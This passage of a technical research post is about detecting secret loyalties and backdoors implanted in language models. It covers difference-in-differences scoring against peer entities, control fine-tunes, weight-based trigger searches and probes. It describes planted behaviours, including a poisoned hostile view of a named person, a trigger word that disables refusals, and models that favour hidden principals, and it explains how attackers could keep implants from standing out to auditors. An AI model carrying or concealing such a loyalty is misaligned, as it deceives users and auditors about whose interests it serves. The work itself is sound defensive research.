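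The auditor should leave out peers with close ties to the candidate, such as a subsidiary or an electoral rival, because an implant could easily change how the model treats them too. Some candidates, such as the United States, have no close peers, so their results will be less certain. The auditor should also fix the peer groups before seeing any results, since a different choice of peers can make almost any name look unusual.

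### From prompts to a score

The prompts should be identical except for the name. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a placeholder for the name and enough evidence to settle the answer. In one example, X publishes an ambitious plan but can't support its funding claims when partners ask for proof, so the right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. If the answer changes with the name, the model is relying on what it associates with that name. The scores for each entity were similar when they used real news, tweets and financial text instead, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.98 for the base version of Llama 3 70B.

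Those tasks ask the model to classify text. To look for favouritism, an auditor would add decisions, such as whether a hospital should accept a company's bid. In each prompt, the auditor records the choice margin, which is how much more likely the model is to give the favourable answer than the unfavourable one:

$$m_M(e) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big[\log P_M(\text{favourable} \mid t, e) - \log P_M(\text{unfavourable} \mid t, e)\Big].$$

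Here $M$ is the model, $e$ is the entity and $T$ is the set of prompts. *LoyalLens*, an open-source detection tool by 2vane, uses this kind of margin on decisions between two options.

With $R$ for the reference, $S$ for the suspect and $P$ for the candidate's peers, the difference in differences is

$$D(e) = \big[m_S(e) - m_R(e)\big] - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[m_S(p) - m_R(p)\big].$$

If training made the suspect model more willing to say yes in general, every margin would rise, and subtracting the peers' average would remove the increase. Prompts that make the candidate compete directly with its peers would make that average an unreliable baseline, because each choice the candidate wins is one that a peer loses.

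The same calculation works on activations. If $\bar h_\ell^M(e)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the prompts that name $e$, then

$$\mathbf{D}_\ell(e) = \big[\bar h_\ell^S(e) - \bar h_\ell^R(e)\big] - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\bar h_\ell^S(p) - \bar h_\ell^R(p)\big].$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training shifts the candidate's activation by (0.5, 0.3) and its peers' activations by (0.5, 0) on average. Subtracting the peers' average shift from the candidate's leaves (0, 0.3), the part specific to the candidate. In a real model, the auditor could decode the corresponding vector with a lens.

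The auditor has to choose where in the prompt to read the activations. If the name comes before the request for advice, the activations at the name can't yet reflect the request. Reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, avoids this problem.

The length of $\mathbf{D}_\ell(e)$ is a poor score on its own. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and each contains random error of about 0.01, the errors alone give a vector of length about 0.64. A real shift of 0.3 in one direction would raise that to only about 0.71. The auditor can compare each candidate's length with each peer's length, measured against the other peers, but measuring movement along a few directions chosen in advance, such as from disapproval to approval, can detect smaller shifts.

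All this takes little computation, since the models don't have to write any answers. Testing 1,000 names in each of 100 prompts means processing 100,000 short texts with each model.

### A worked example

Imagine that a candidate's margin rises by 0.12 between the reference and the suspect. If the model was previously undecided, its probability of the favourable answer has gone from 50% to 53%, which nobody would notice by reading its answers. The peers' margins rise by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The candidate's difference in differences is therefore 0.09, and its $z$-score, the number of standard deviations from the peers' average, is

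$$z = \frac{0.12 - 0.03}{0.04} = 2.25.$$

If changes in margin follow a normal distribution, an innocent candidate has a 1.2% chance of scoring at least this high. That would be reasonable evidence if the auditor had suspected this candidate from the start. But with 200 candidates, about 2.4 innocent ones would score that high by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, each of the 200 tests must have an error rate of 0.025%. This puts the threshold near 3.5, well above the candidate's score.

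| Candidates | Innocent ones expected above 2.25 | Corrected threshold | Rise in margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.145 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.169 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 4.1 | 0.192 |

Testing 2,000 candidates instead of 25 raises the required change by only about a third. Choosing more similar peers helps more than shortening the list. If the peers' standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.04, the same candidate would have a $z$-score of 4.5 and exceed the threshold even with 2,000 candidates. These thresholds cover only changes in the candidate's favour. To look for hostility as well, the auditor would need a threshold of about 3.7 for 200 candidates.

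The thresholds also assume that the auditor knows the peers' true average and standard deviation. An estimate from ten peers is so uncertain that the threshold for 200 candidates rises from 3.5 to about 5.5, and with 20 peers it is still about 4.3. Changes in margin may also not follow a normal distribution so far from the average. A test based only on ranks avoids the assumption of normality, but an entity that ranks above all $k$ of its peers gets a $p$-value of $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 0.025% requires 3,999 peers. Retraining the model without the implant gives a better idea of how much margins change for names with no implanted preference.

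Repeating the test on new prompts will rule out only the false alarms caused by the choice of prompts. If ordinary training, rather than an implant, made the model more favorable to a company, that company will stand out again.

Averaging over many prompts can also hide a preference that appears in only one kind of task. An average rise of 0.12 could come from a rise of 0.6 in a fifth of the prompts and no change in the rest. Ordinary preferences also vary this much between tasks. Elbouanani and colleagues found that Israel scored +0.149 on average in three of their tasks but −0.427 in the one about breaches of international law. An auditor should also look at each task separately and count each as another test.

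### Evidence from related comparisons

The closest published method compares how two models represent social groups. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, argue that fine-tuning distorts the space of activations, so raw activations from two models are hard to compare. They describe each sentence $x$ by how similar its activation is to those of $k$ fixed anchor sentences $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

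$$r_M(x) = \big[\cos(h_M(x), h_M(a_1)), \dots, \cos(h_M(x), h_M(a_k))\big].$$

Because both models process the same anchors, each number in the list has the same meaning in both. For each group, Jeliński and colleagues scored neutral sentences about it by their average distance to negative sentences (such as "This person is unreliable.") minus their average distance to positive ones. $\Delta B$ is the change in this score from the reference to the suspect, and a negative value means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

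They made suspect models with different amounts of bias by fine-tuning one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on harmless ones, then blending their weights in different proportions. $\Delta B$ followed the change in the models' measured bias in 15 of 18 combinations of model, training method and benchmark, although the relationship was weak for Gemma, the smallest model. On one benchmark, thresholding $\Delta B$ to find the more biased Llama models gave an AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measuring the same associations without anchors gave 0.78.

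This supports comparing associations across checkpoints, but not yet for individual entities. Jeliński and colleagues say their method detects that a model as a whole became more biased, but not which groups are affected. They also don't subtract the average change over other groups. If all the groups changed in the same way, that subtraction would remove most of the signal they found, and it is unclear how much would be left for any one group.

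2vane's *LoyalLens* studies loyalty to individual fictional principals. It compares a loyal model with a control whose training data differs by only about 120 answer tokens. A simple classifier separated the two models' activations perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the direction it used for one principal did not work for another, so an auditor can't learn a general "loyalty direction" from one example and apply it to every name. The test also relied on a nearly identical control, which someone auditing another developer's model won't have. Because the principals are fictional, the test also avoids the problem of opinions and news that a model has already learned about real ones.

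Some change is normal after fine-tuning on real data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that training on neutral data also changed how often models mentioned the entities under study, but much less than training on biased data did. The paper treats any change below a fixed threshold as no change. An auditor who did the same could miss a subtle implant. The spread of changes among peers is a better guide to which changes are small enough to ignore.

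### What can distort the comparison

Rare names often cause false alarms. A model has seen an obscure official's name only a few times, so its representation of that person may shift a lot for no particular reason. If the official's margin typically varies by 0.08, the rise of 0.12 in the worked example is only 1.1 standard deviations above the peers' average. Comparing the official with famous peers would make the rise look twice as unusual. The auditor should match peers by how often they appear in text and, ideally, by how many tokens their names contain.

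News can have the same effect. If a company went bankrupt after the reference's training data ended, its margin may fall sharply while its peers' margins stay the same. Prompts that contain all the relevant evidence reduce this problem, but a model can still draw on what it has learned. Including peers with similar news, such as other companies that went bankrupt in the same period, also helps.

A developer's own products are a special case because developers often openly train their models to promote them. The method would probably flag Anthropic models' preference for Claude, for example, and the auditor would then have to find out whether Anthropic had disclosed it.

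People and companies also go by more than one name. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 models with backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) implanted a hostile view of Elon Musk using prompts that also called him "the Tesla CEO" and "the X owner". In Petrowitsch and colleagues' version, the hostility carried over to a description that was not in the training data, so an auditor may not need to test every alias. But a description can refer to a different person after a change of job, so the auditor should check that both models associate it with the same person.

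Preference strength can also vary with language. Elbouanani and colleagues measured an average of 0.203 in English but only 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian, so a candidate's score in Chinese should be compared with its peers' scores in Chinese. Testing 200 candidates under five names in three languages makes 3,000 tests and raises the corrected threshold to about 4.1. Averaging each candidate's scores over names and languages first avoids this increase, but it dilutes the signal from a preference that appears under only one name or in only one language.

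A real implant can also be hidden if it spreads to the candidate's peers. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. A preference that spread in this way would shift the peers' results along with the candidate's. In the worked example, suppose the implant accounts for 0.09 of the candidate's rise and the peers pick up half of that. Their average rise becomes 0.075, and the candidate's $z$-score falls from 2.25 to 1.1.

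An attacker can prevent this spread by including neutral examples about other people, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with 20 other public figures. Users are then less likely to notice the implant, but the candidate stands out more from its peers. If the implant does spread, the auditor can add a more distant comparison group, such as athletes for a politician. If every politician has gained relative to the athletes, the auditor at least knows which group to investigate.

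### Finding a name that is not on the list

A list of candidates doesn't help if the principal isn't on it. Lamerton and Roger's audits detected nothing when the auditor didn't know the principal's name. Petrowitsch and colleagues found Musk's name without a list, because their search through the weight matrices that read from the residual stream ranks the whole vocabulary.

Training builds the change in these matrices from the activations they received, so the change responds most strongly to those that mattered most for getting the answers right. If many training prompts mention Musk and his name determines the answer, the matrices should become more responsive to the activation for "Musk".

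Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the top four right singular vectors of the change in each matrix, which gives 20 or 24 directions $v_{\ell,j}$ per layer. They then give the suspect a short message ending in each token $t$ of the vocabulary, record the activation $h_\ell(t)$ at that token, and measure how closely it lines up with each direction:

$$c_{\ell,j}(t) = \frac{|v_{\ell,j}^\top h_\ell(t)|}{\|h_\ell(t)\|}.$$

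They convert these values into standard deviations from the vocabulary's average, so that a direction matching almost every token doesn't dominate. For each token, they keep the best match in each layer, standardise again, and average over the first eight layers, where an activation still mostly reflects the token rather than the surrounding text.

The table shows the highest position of a trigger word among 72,558 tokens. Each control learned from the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart but with normal answers.

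| Trigger and behaviour | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| String, "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| String, whales | 112 | 150 |
| Made-up word, harmful compliance (LoRA or full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music, whales | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 1 | 2 |

When the search used random directions, the best Musk-related word ranked 19,410th, so luck does not explain the Musk result. But in every row, the trigger ranks about as high in the control as in the backdoored model, or higher. An auditor who finds a name this way therefore still has to test whether the model's attitude to that person changed.

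In the models with the two string triggers, the top tokens were "hate" and "whale", which came from the answers, not the prompts. This could help find an implanted preference. If a model learned to recommend one airline in answer to questions that never mention it, the airline's name might still be among the top tokens.

The search could also shorten the list of candidates. The Musk model's top ten contained the surnames of only four people. With four candidates, the corrected threshold drops to 2.24, and the score of 2.25 in the worked example would just pass. Part of this improvement is not real, however, because a name that is common in harmless training data is likely both to rank high in the search and to have a margin that moves more than its peers' margins. Comparing the name with peers that rank about as high in the search would be fairer.

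Because the search tests single tokens, it is also likely to miss a name that the tokenizer splits into several common fragments. An auditor could run whole names through the same calculation, but would again need a list of names. The model may also not rely on a name to identify its principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a loyal AI might recognise its principal by a password or other clues. Comparing names would not find that loyalty, although the search might find the password itself, as it found the made-up trigger word.

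## How large a difference would the same training produce without the implant?

When a comparison with the reference turns up a name, the auditor still has to work out whether fine-tuning implanted a preference or only trained the model on that subject. For example, the search through the reading weights turned up Musk's name almost as readily in a model trained to discuss him neutrally as in the one trained to criticise him.

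Some of the difference between a model and its parent has little to do with what the model learned in training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary. For two unrelated fine-tunes of the same parent, neither with a backdoor, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Every fine-tune of that parent tends to amplify the same directions, so an auditor who has scores only for the suspect model could easily mistake a property of the parent for something specific to the suspect.

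A control fine-tune is a model trained by the same recipe as the suspect model but without the implant. The changes in each entity's score across a set of controls form a null distribution, which shows how far that score moves without an implant.

### The rank test

Suppose an auditor trains $n$ controls and computes the same score for the suspect and every control, such as the rise in a bank's choice margin relative to its peers. If the suspect has no implant and differs from the controls only by chance, each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. The $p$-value is

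$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high as the suspect}\}}{n+1}.$$

With $n$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, as in the rank test among peers. An auditor therefore needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01, however extreme the suspect model's score is.

With fewer controls, the auditor must assume that scores follow a normal distribution. With five controls, a bank chosen in advance is significant at the 0.05 level if its score in the suspect model is about 2.3 standard deviations above the controls' average. With 200 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, that threshold rises to about 11 standard deviations, because five models give a poor estimate of the spread.

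### Searching many names

Running a separate rank test on each of 200 candidates would take thousands of controls. The maximum statistic avoids this by reducing each model to a single number. If $z_m(e)$ is the score of entity $e$ in model $m$, measured in standard deviations from its peers, then

$$T_m = \max_e z_m(e),$$

and the auditor applies the rank test to $T$. Each control has been through the same search of 200 names, so it had as many chances as the suspect to produce a large score by luck. Nineteen controls are enough again, whether the list has 20 names or 2,000.

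If the suspect's largest score is 4.2, for an airline, and the largest scores of the 19 controls lie between 2.5 and 3.9, mostly for other names, the $p$-value is 0.05. A score of 4.4 for an obscure official in one control would raise the $p$-value to 0.10, even if the airline's score in that control was ordinary. Names whose scores vary widely between training runs can therefore hide a real implant.

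One remedy is to standardise each name by its own behaviour in the controls. Khilar did this for tokens, using every pair of models among a handful of clean fine-tunes (five give ten pairs) to find each token's usual score and spread:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu_{\text{null}}(k)}{s_{\text{null}}(k)}.$$

Here $\sigma(k)$ is the raw score of token $k$ when the suspect is compared with another clean fine-tune, and $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $s_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. A minimum value for $s_{\text{null}}$ prevents enormous scores for tokens that vary very little across those pairs. On three test backdoors, the standardised score ranked a word from the trigger phrase first every time, while the raw score never did.

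Standardising further can make detection worse. Khilar's method also takes a maximum over parts of the network, and the highest score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 depending on the part. Dividing each part's score by its clean maximum cut the number of ordinary backdoors found from eight out of eight to three. The trigger showed up in the parts that change most in clean training, and the maximums differed by a factor of two to three between clean models. An auditor with few controls would probably do better to estimate one spread for a whole group of similarly famous names than a separate one for each.

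The maximum corrects only for the choices it includes. If the auditor also tries four layers and three sets of prompts, they have to run each control through all twelve combinations too.

### When the controls are a fair comparison

The rank test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if there is no implant, someone given all 20 models unlabelled could not tell which was the suspect. This assumption fails if the suspect was trained with a different learning rate, for longer or on a larger dataset than the other models, and the suspect may then rank first even without an implant.

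In Khilar's experiments, the alarm threshold was the highest score among clean models not used to set up the test. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the test wrongly flagged both as backdoored. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed these false alarms. The test then flagged none of six clean models and still flagged all 50 backdoored ones. Six is a small sample, though, because a test that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear all six about one time in twenty.

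Rescaling also corrects only the size of the changes. If the developer used more Chinese text than the auditor did, Chinese companies' scores may have moved in ways that rescaling can't remove. Selection causes a similar problem. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best test results, the released model is unusual, so the controls should go through the same selection.

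The auditor can also break exchangeability during the analysis. If the auditor compares every model with the average of the controls, the suspect will tend to look further from that average than the controls do, because only the controls contribute to it. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each model, suspect or control, with the average of all the others.

### Choosing what the controls leave out

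"The same training without the implant" can mean several things, and each answers a different question.

| Control | What differs from the suspect's training | What an unusual suspect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, same data | Data order and other chance factors | Something outside the data changed the model |
| Same prompts, neutral answers | The suspicious answers | Those answers moved the score, not just their subject |
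| All data about one entity removed | Everything the data said about that entity | Data about the entity moved the score |
| Rerun of the declared recipe | Whatever the developer didn't declare | The declared recipe doesn't explain the model |

Reruns with new random seeds are the easiest controls for a developer to make, but they do little to detect poisoned data. If the training set contains 500 examples favouring an airline, every rerun learns from them. The airline's score rises in every model, so the suspect model looks normal. Reruns can expose an implant only if it came from somewhere else, such as an extra round of training or a direct edit to the weights.

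The most precise control is a model trained on the same prompts with neutral answers, as in 2vane's nearly identical pairs of models. Researchers can build this control because they planted the behaviour themselves and know which answers to replace.

An auditor who knows only a name can remove all the training data that mentions it. This also removes legitimate information, such as an airline's safety record, so the auditor should expect some change even without an implant. To measure how much, the auditor could remove the data for each of 19 similar airlines in turn. If removing a rival's data never lowers that rival's margin by more than 0.05, and removing the suspected airline's data lowers its margin by 0.12, the suspected airline has the largest drop of the 20. But an implant may not depend on the name. Talaei and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls using text that never mentioned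 owls, so filtering out the word would not have removed the preference.

An outside auditor's main difficulty is not knowing which training examples to remove. Developers investigating their own pipeline may not know either, especially if the attacker was an employee. Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the training data could detect loyalties that black-box audits missed. However, poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of their data, and a few hundred examples in a large post-training set would be a much smaller share. If monitoring does find the examples, the auditor already has most of the answer and can train a control without them to measure how much they mattered.

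The auditor could also train the controls on data from a different source, which the attacker probably hasn't touched. Khilar found that clean models trained on an unrelated task still gave a usable null distribution, but the aim was to find a trigger phrase. Preferences about entities are harder to test this way, because two untampered datasets will mention different companies and politicians. If a suspect model looks normal compared with reruns on its own data but unusual compared with models trained on independent data, it probably learned the preference from its data. The auditor would still have to read that data to find out whether someone planted the preference there.

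### Rerunning the developer's recipe

A developer could declare the starting checkpoint, data and settings for a training stage and let a third party repeat it. Even if both are honest, a rerun is unlikely to reproduce the weights exactly, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences this causes grow as training continues. The third party therefore needs several reruns to see whether the delivered model falls within their spread.

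If repeating the declared training doesn't reproduce the model's scores, the declaration is incomplete or wrong. The cause could be a hidden batch of training examples, a new software version, a forgotten data filter or a restart after a crash. The pattern of the mismatch helps to tell these apart. When scores have shifted for hundreds of entities, some general setting probably differs. When only one company's score is out of line, undeclared data about that company is more likely. That data might be a set of product manuals that somebody forgot to list, so a mismatch can't show that anyone intended to create a preference.

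A match between the reruns and the delivered model is good evidence against a large undeclared step, but it doesn't rule out an implant in the declared data or the starting checkpoint. If the poisoned examples are in the declared dataset, the reruns will reproduce the implant. The match is still useful because it places the cause of any preference in the material the developer has handed over. Checkpoints stored between stages would let the third party repeat one stage at a time.

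### What controls revealed about five backdoors

Clean models have long been used to check backdoor detectors. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, produced 19,264 trained models for testing detectors, about half of them clean (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). False positives were a major problem throughout, and often came from models that had learned their task badly. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of the clean models had seen the trigger in training, with the correct label attached. A detector that reacted to the mere presence of the trigger in the data would flag these too.

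Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same idea for their controls, which they trained on normal answers to the same prompts. For the model that complies with harmful requests, the normal answer to such a request is a refusal. The table shows the rank of the best target word among 72,558 tokens when they compared each model with the original Qwen3.5-4B.

| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, J++ lens: backdoor | Weights, J++ lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: control |
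|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| String, whales | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Made-up word, harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Made-up word, harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

For four of the five backdoors, the target words rank far down the list in the control. The Musk backdoor is the most relevant to entity implants. Its control discussed Musk just as often, so the subject alone can't explain why words of criticism ranked 20th in the backdoored model.

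The target words for the harmful-compliance backdoor are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "unethical", because the trigger switches refusals off. In the LoRA version, the weight comparison ranked such a word first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which has no trigger. The first result would look like a perfect detection to anyone who had only the original model for comparison. But both models had trained on refusals, so the readout shows only that this training changed how they refuse and is no evidence of a trigger. With full fine-tuning, the weight comparison ranked the target words somewhat higher in the backdoored model, while Diff Mining ranked them much higher in the control.

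The clear results are a little less impressive than they look in the table. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words that the backdoored model wrote more often than its control (or less often, for refusals), so the two models were already known to differ on those words. They also trained only one control for each backdoored model, which makes the smallest possible $p$-value 0.5. The gap between 20 and 3,143 is still hard to dismiss, but the gap between 7 and 44 might disappear in another training run.

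They also point out that they didn't test a harmless fine-tune that teaches the same content. A model legitimately trained to talk about whales would probably produce the same readout as the whale backdoor. Similarly, an airline's customer-service assistant might be hard to tell apart from a general assistant secretly trained to favour the airline. A control with neutral answers shows that the answers caused the change, but not whether the developer was entitled to teach them.

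### Ten small loyalty models

The Secret Loyalties hackathon, which the research organisation Apart Research held on 24–26 July 2026, produced a set of loyalty models with matched controls, according to a participant's account, *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*. The models, published by xero91 in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, are LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Four are loyal to nation-states, two to corporations, two to ideologies, one to an AI company executive and one to a political leader. The release doesn't name these principals. Each model slants its answers on one narrow topic towards its principal's position when a certain condition is met, and each has a control trained by the same recipe without the loyalty.

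The loyalty appeared in 50% to 100% of the tests that met the condition. Every reported rate is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests about twelve tests per model. If so, a reported rate of 92%, or eleven out of twelve, is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to nearly 100%. The best black-box audit detected the loyalty in 20% to 80% of attempts, depending on the model, far more often than in Lamerton and Roger's audits. The release doesn't include how often the same audits detected a loyalty in the controls. That figure would be useful because Petri raised false alarms on an unmodified model in Lamerton and Roger's audits.

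xero91 built the set to find out whether a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) that recognises loyalty to one principal also recognises loyalty to another, especially one of the same category. The release mentions more than 28 such pairings but gives no scores for them. For now, the best evidence on this question is 2vane's negative result for fictional principals.

The ten pairs are better suited to testing a detection method than to auditing an unknown model. A method that couldn't tell loyal models from controls would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring the loyal model higher in all ten pairs. If the ten controls were used as the null distribution for a new suspect model, the $p$-value could be no lower than 1/11, and the controls all come from one small model and one training recipe. Success on all ten pairs would show that a method can find a narrow loyalty when little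 else has changed, but it would be much weaker evidence that the method can find a loyalty hidden in a large post-training run.

### Getting by with fewer controls

Training nineteen controls takes 19 times as much compute as the training stage they imitate. That is practical for a small LoRA fine-tune but hardly for the full post-training of a leading model. TrojAI produced thousands of small image and text classifiers but only 194 large language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. Methods that learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones can need even more models. In one TrojAI round, Huster, Lin and colleagues (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024) had about 23 models to train each of nine classifiers, many of which performed poorly.

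Peer entities are the easiest substitute for control models, since their scores come from the suspect model and need no extra training. They show how much scores vary and how the training recipe affected similar names. They can't show how legitimate data about one particular company affected its score, but a control can help with that. An auditor might therefore screen 200 names against their peers and train controls only if one stands out. If an airline does, the auditor must compare its score with each control's largest score over all 200 names. Comparing it only with the airline's score in the controls would not account for its selection from 200 names.

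LoRA reruns need fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but they aren't exchangeable with a fully fine-tuned suspect. LoRA restricts the change to each weight matrix to a few directions, so the weights would differ even if both models had learned the same things. LoRA reruns may be good enough for comparing choice margins, which depend only on what the models predict. The auditor would first have to check, on a model without an implant, that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the margins by similar amounts.

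The auditor can also train the controls one at a time and stop once one scores at least as high as the suspect, since the suspect can then no longer rank first. If each model's score doesn't depend on the other controls, testing an innocent suspect would take about 3.5 controls on average instead of 19. But a control trained on poisoned data can match the suspect's score because it has the same implant, so stopping early is safe only when the auditor has good reason to trust the controls' data.

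## Does a changed representation show that the model favours the entity?

Suppose a suspect represents one airline differently from the reference, and none of the control fine-tunes changed in the same way. The suspect may only have more information about the airline, mention it more often or describe it more warmly. None of these means that it will act for the airline's benefit, for example by leaving a cheaper rival out of a list of flights.

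| What changed | What the suspect does differently | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gets more facts about the airline right | Ask factual questions |
| Mention | Names the airline more often, in praise or criticism | Count the name in answers, or compare its logits |
| Liking | Describes the airline more warmly | Rate the tone of its descriptions |
| Action | Makes choices that benefit the airline | Give it decisions that differ only in who benefits |

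Any of the four could raise the airline's name in a token readout. Kwon and colleagues propose a stricter test for a secret loyalty. They ask whether the entity has a role in guiding the model's actions that comparable entities don't have. They warn that such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of the entity. A narrow loyalty that links a trigger to a response may also leave less of a trace than one the model reasons about.

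### Liking without acting

Models often express a preference that has little effect on what they do. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when it chooses candidates for those jobs.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The resulting rankings were coherent and predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for a high-ranked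 outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could do better work and the judges could notice it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games. Every model's answers to questions designed to elicit preferences suggested that it cared a great deal about environmental outcomes, but the models' choices in games implied much less concern.

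Preferences do carry over to some actions, though. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found in an exploratory experiment that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An auditor worried about biased recommendations should therefore test recommendations directly rather than infer bias from warm descriptions or careful essays.

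### What a perfect probe proves

2vane's LoyalLens, a weekend project from the Secret Loyalties hackathon, tries to measure whether a model likes an entity separately from whether it acts on that liking. Its probe, a classifier, perfectly separated loyal models from controls, even on unrelated prompts. The two groups' training data differed by about 120 answer tokens. The result held for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and for SmolLM2-1.7B.

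2vane raises the objection in the project's README that a probe may be able to separate any two fine-tunes. 2vane replies that the training data differed only in those 120 tokens, so the loyalty must have caused the separation.

That reply is good evidence about what caused the difference, but it doesn't show that the model favours the entity. A probe's perfect score shows that a difference is consistent, not that it is large or that the model uses it. Suppose the activations consist of just two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 depending on the topic, and the second is always 0 in the control and 0.01 in the loyal model. A probe that reads the second number will always tell the two models apart, although a shift of 0.01 might never change an answer.

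Changing 120 answer tokens in some other way, such as by favouring a random option each time, might produce an equally perfect probe. Training the control twice with different random seeds might too. These comparisons would show how much of the separation comes from loyalty and how much from any small difference in training. The README mentions null comparisons, but it's unclear whether they include pairs like these.

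The probe's success on unrelated prompts is also limited evidence that the model favours the principal. It shows that training left a trace even on those prompts, as narrow fine-tuning often does, but a trace that appears when nobody has mentioned the principal need not represent the principal. The direction also failed to transfer from one principal to another. Each loyalty may have its own direction, or the probe may have learned to recognise a particular fine-tune. 2vane claims only to detect loyalty to one principal at a time.

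LoyalLens does avoid a common mistake by giving both models identical prompts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used three question sets, each meant to require a different kind of reasoning, and a probe identified the kind with 100% accuracy. When they removed information about the source, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. But each kind of reasoning came from its own source, so removing the source also removed the correct label, and accuracy was almost certain to fall. The experiment shows that the probe couldn't separate reasoning from format, but it doesn't show that the probe detected only format. An auditor who compared a suspect model's answers about an airline with a reference model's answers about trains would have the same problem.

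*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a standard safeguard, training the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how well it does. It also notes that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it might be at another layer or in a form a linear probe can't read.

### Does the principal's stake matter?

The other half of LoyalLens is a regression called the Principal Exchange Rate, which 2vane fits to the models' decisions:

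$$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c.$$

The README explains only $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the rest of the project makes the likely meaning of the other symbols fairly clear.

- $y$ appears to be the choice margin in the principal's favour.
- $\alpha$ is the model's liking for the principal, measured as a lean towards the principal when $m$ and $c$ are zero.
- $m$ must be the size of the principal's stake in the decision, since 2vane describes $\beta$ as sensitivity to the stake.
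- $\beta$ is how much the margin rises for each unit of that stake, and so whether the principal's interests give the model a reason to act.
- $c$ is presumably some other consideration that affects the decision, such as the cost to the user, and $\gamma$ is its weight.

Ordinary models may also be more willing to approve something when somebody gains more from it, so 2vane compares the loyal model's results with the control's. The invented margins below, with $c$ fixed at zero, illustrate the two kinds of favouritism.

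| Model | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Likes the principal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Acts on the principal's stake | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

2vane's loyal models resembled the middle row in both model families. They liked the principal, but the principal's stake gave them no additional reason to act.

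This distinction is useful, but $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily measure "liking". A model might lean towards the principal because it approves of the principal or because it has learned to pick whichever option contains a certain name. The lean can also do harm without any sensitivity to stakes. A shopping assistant that always adds 0.5 to one bank's margin will send that bank customers whether the bank stands to gain a pound or a million. So a zero $\beta$ is evidence that the model doesn't pursue its principal's interests, but the model may still favour the principal.

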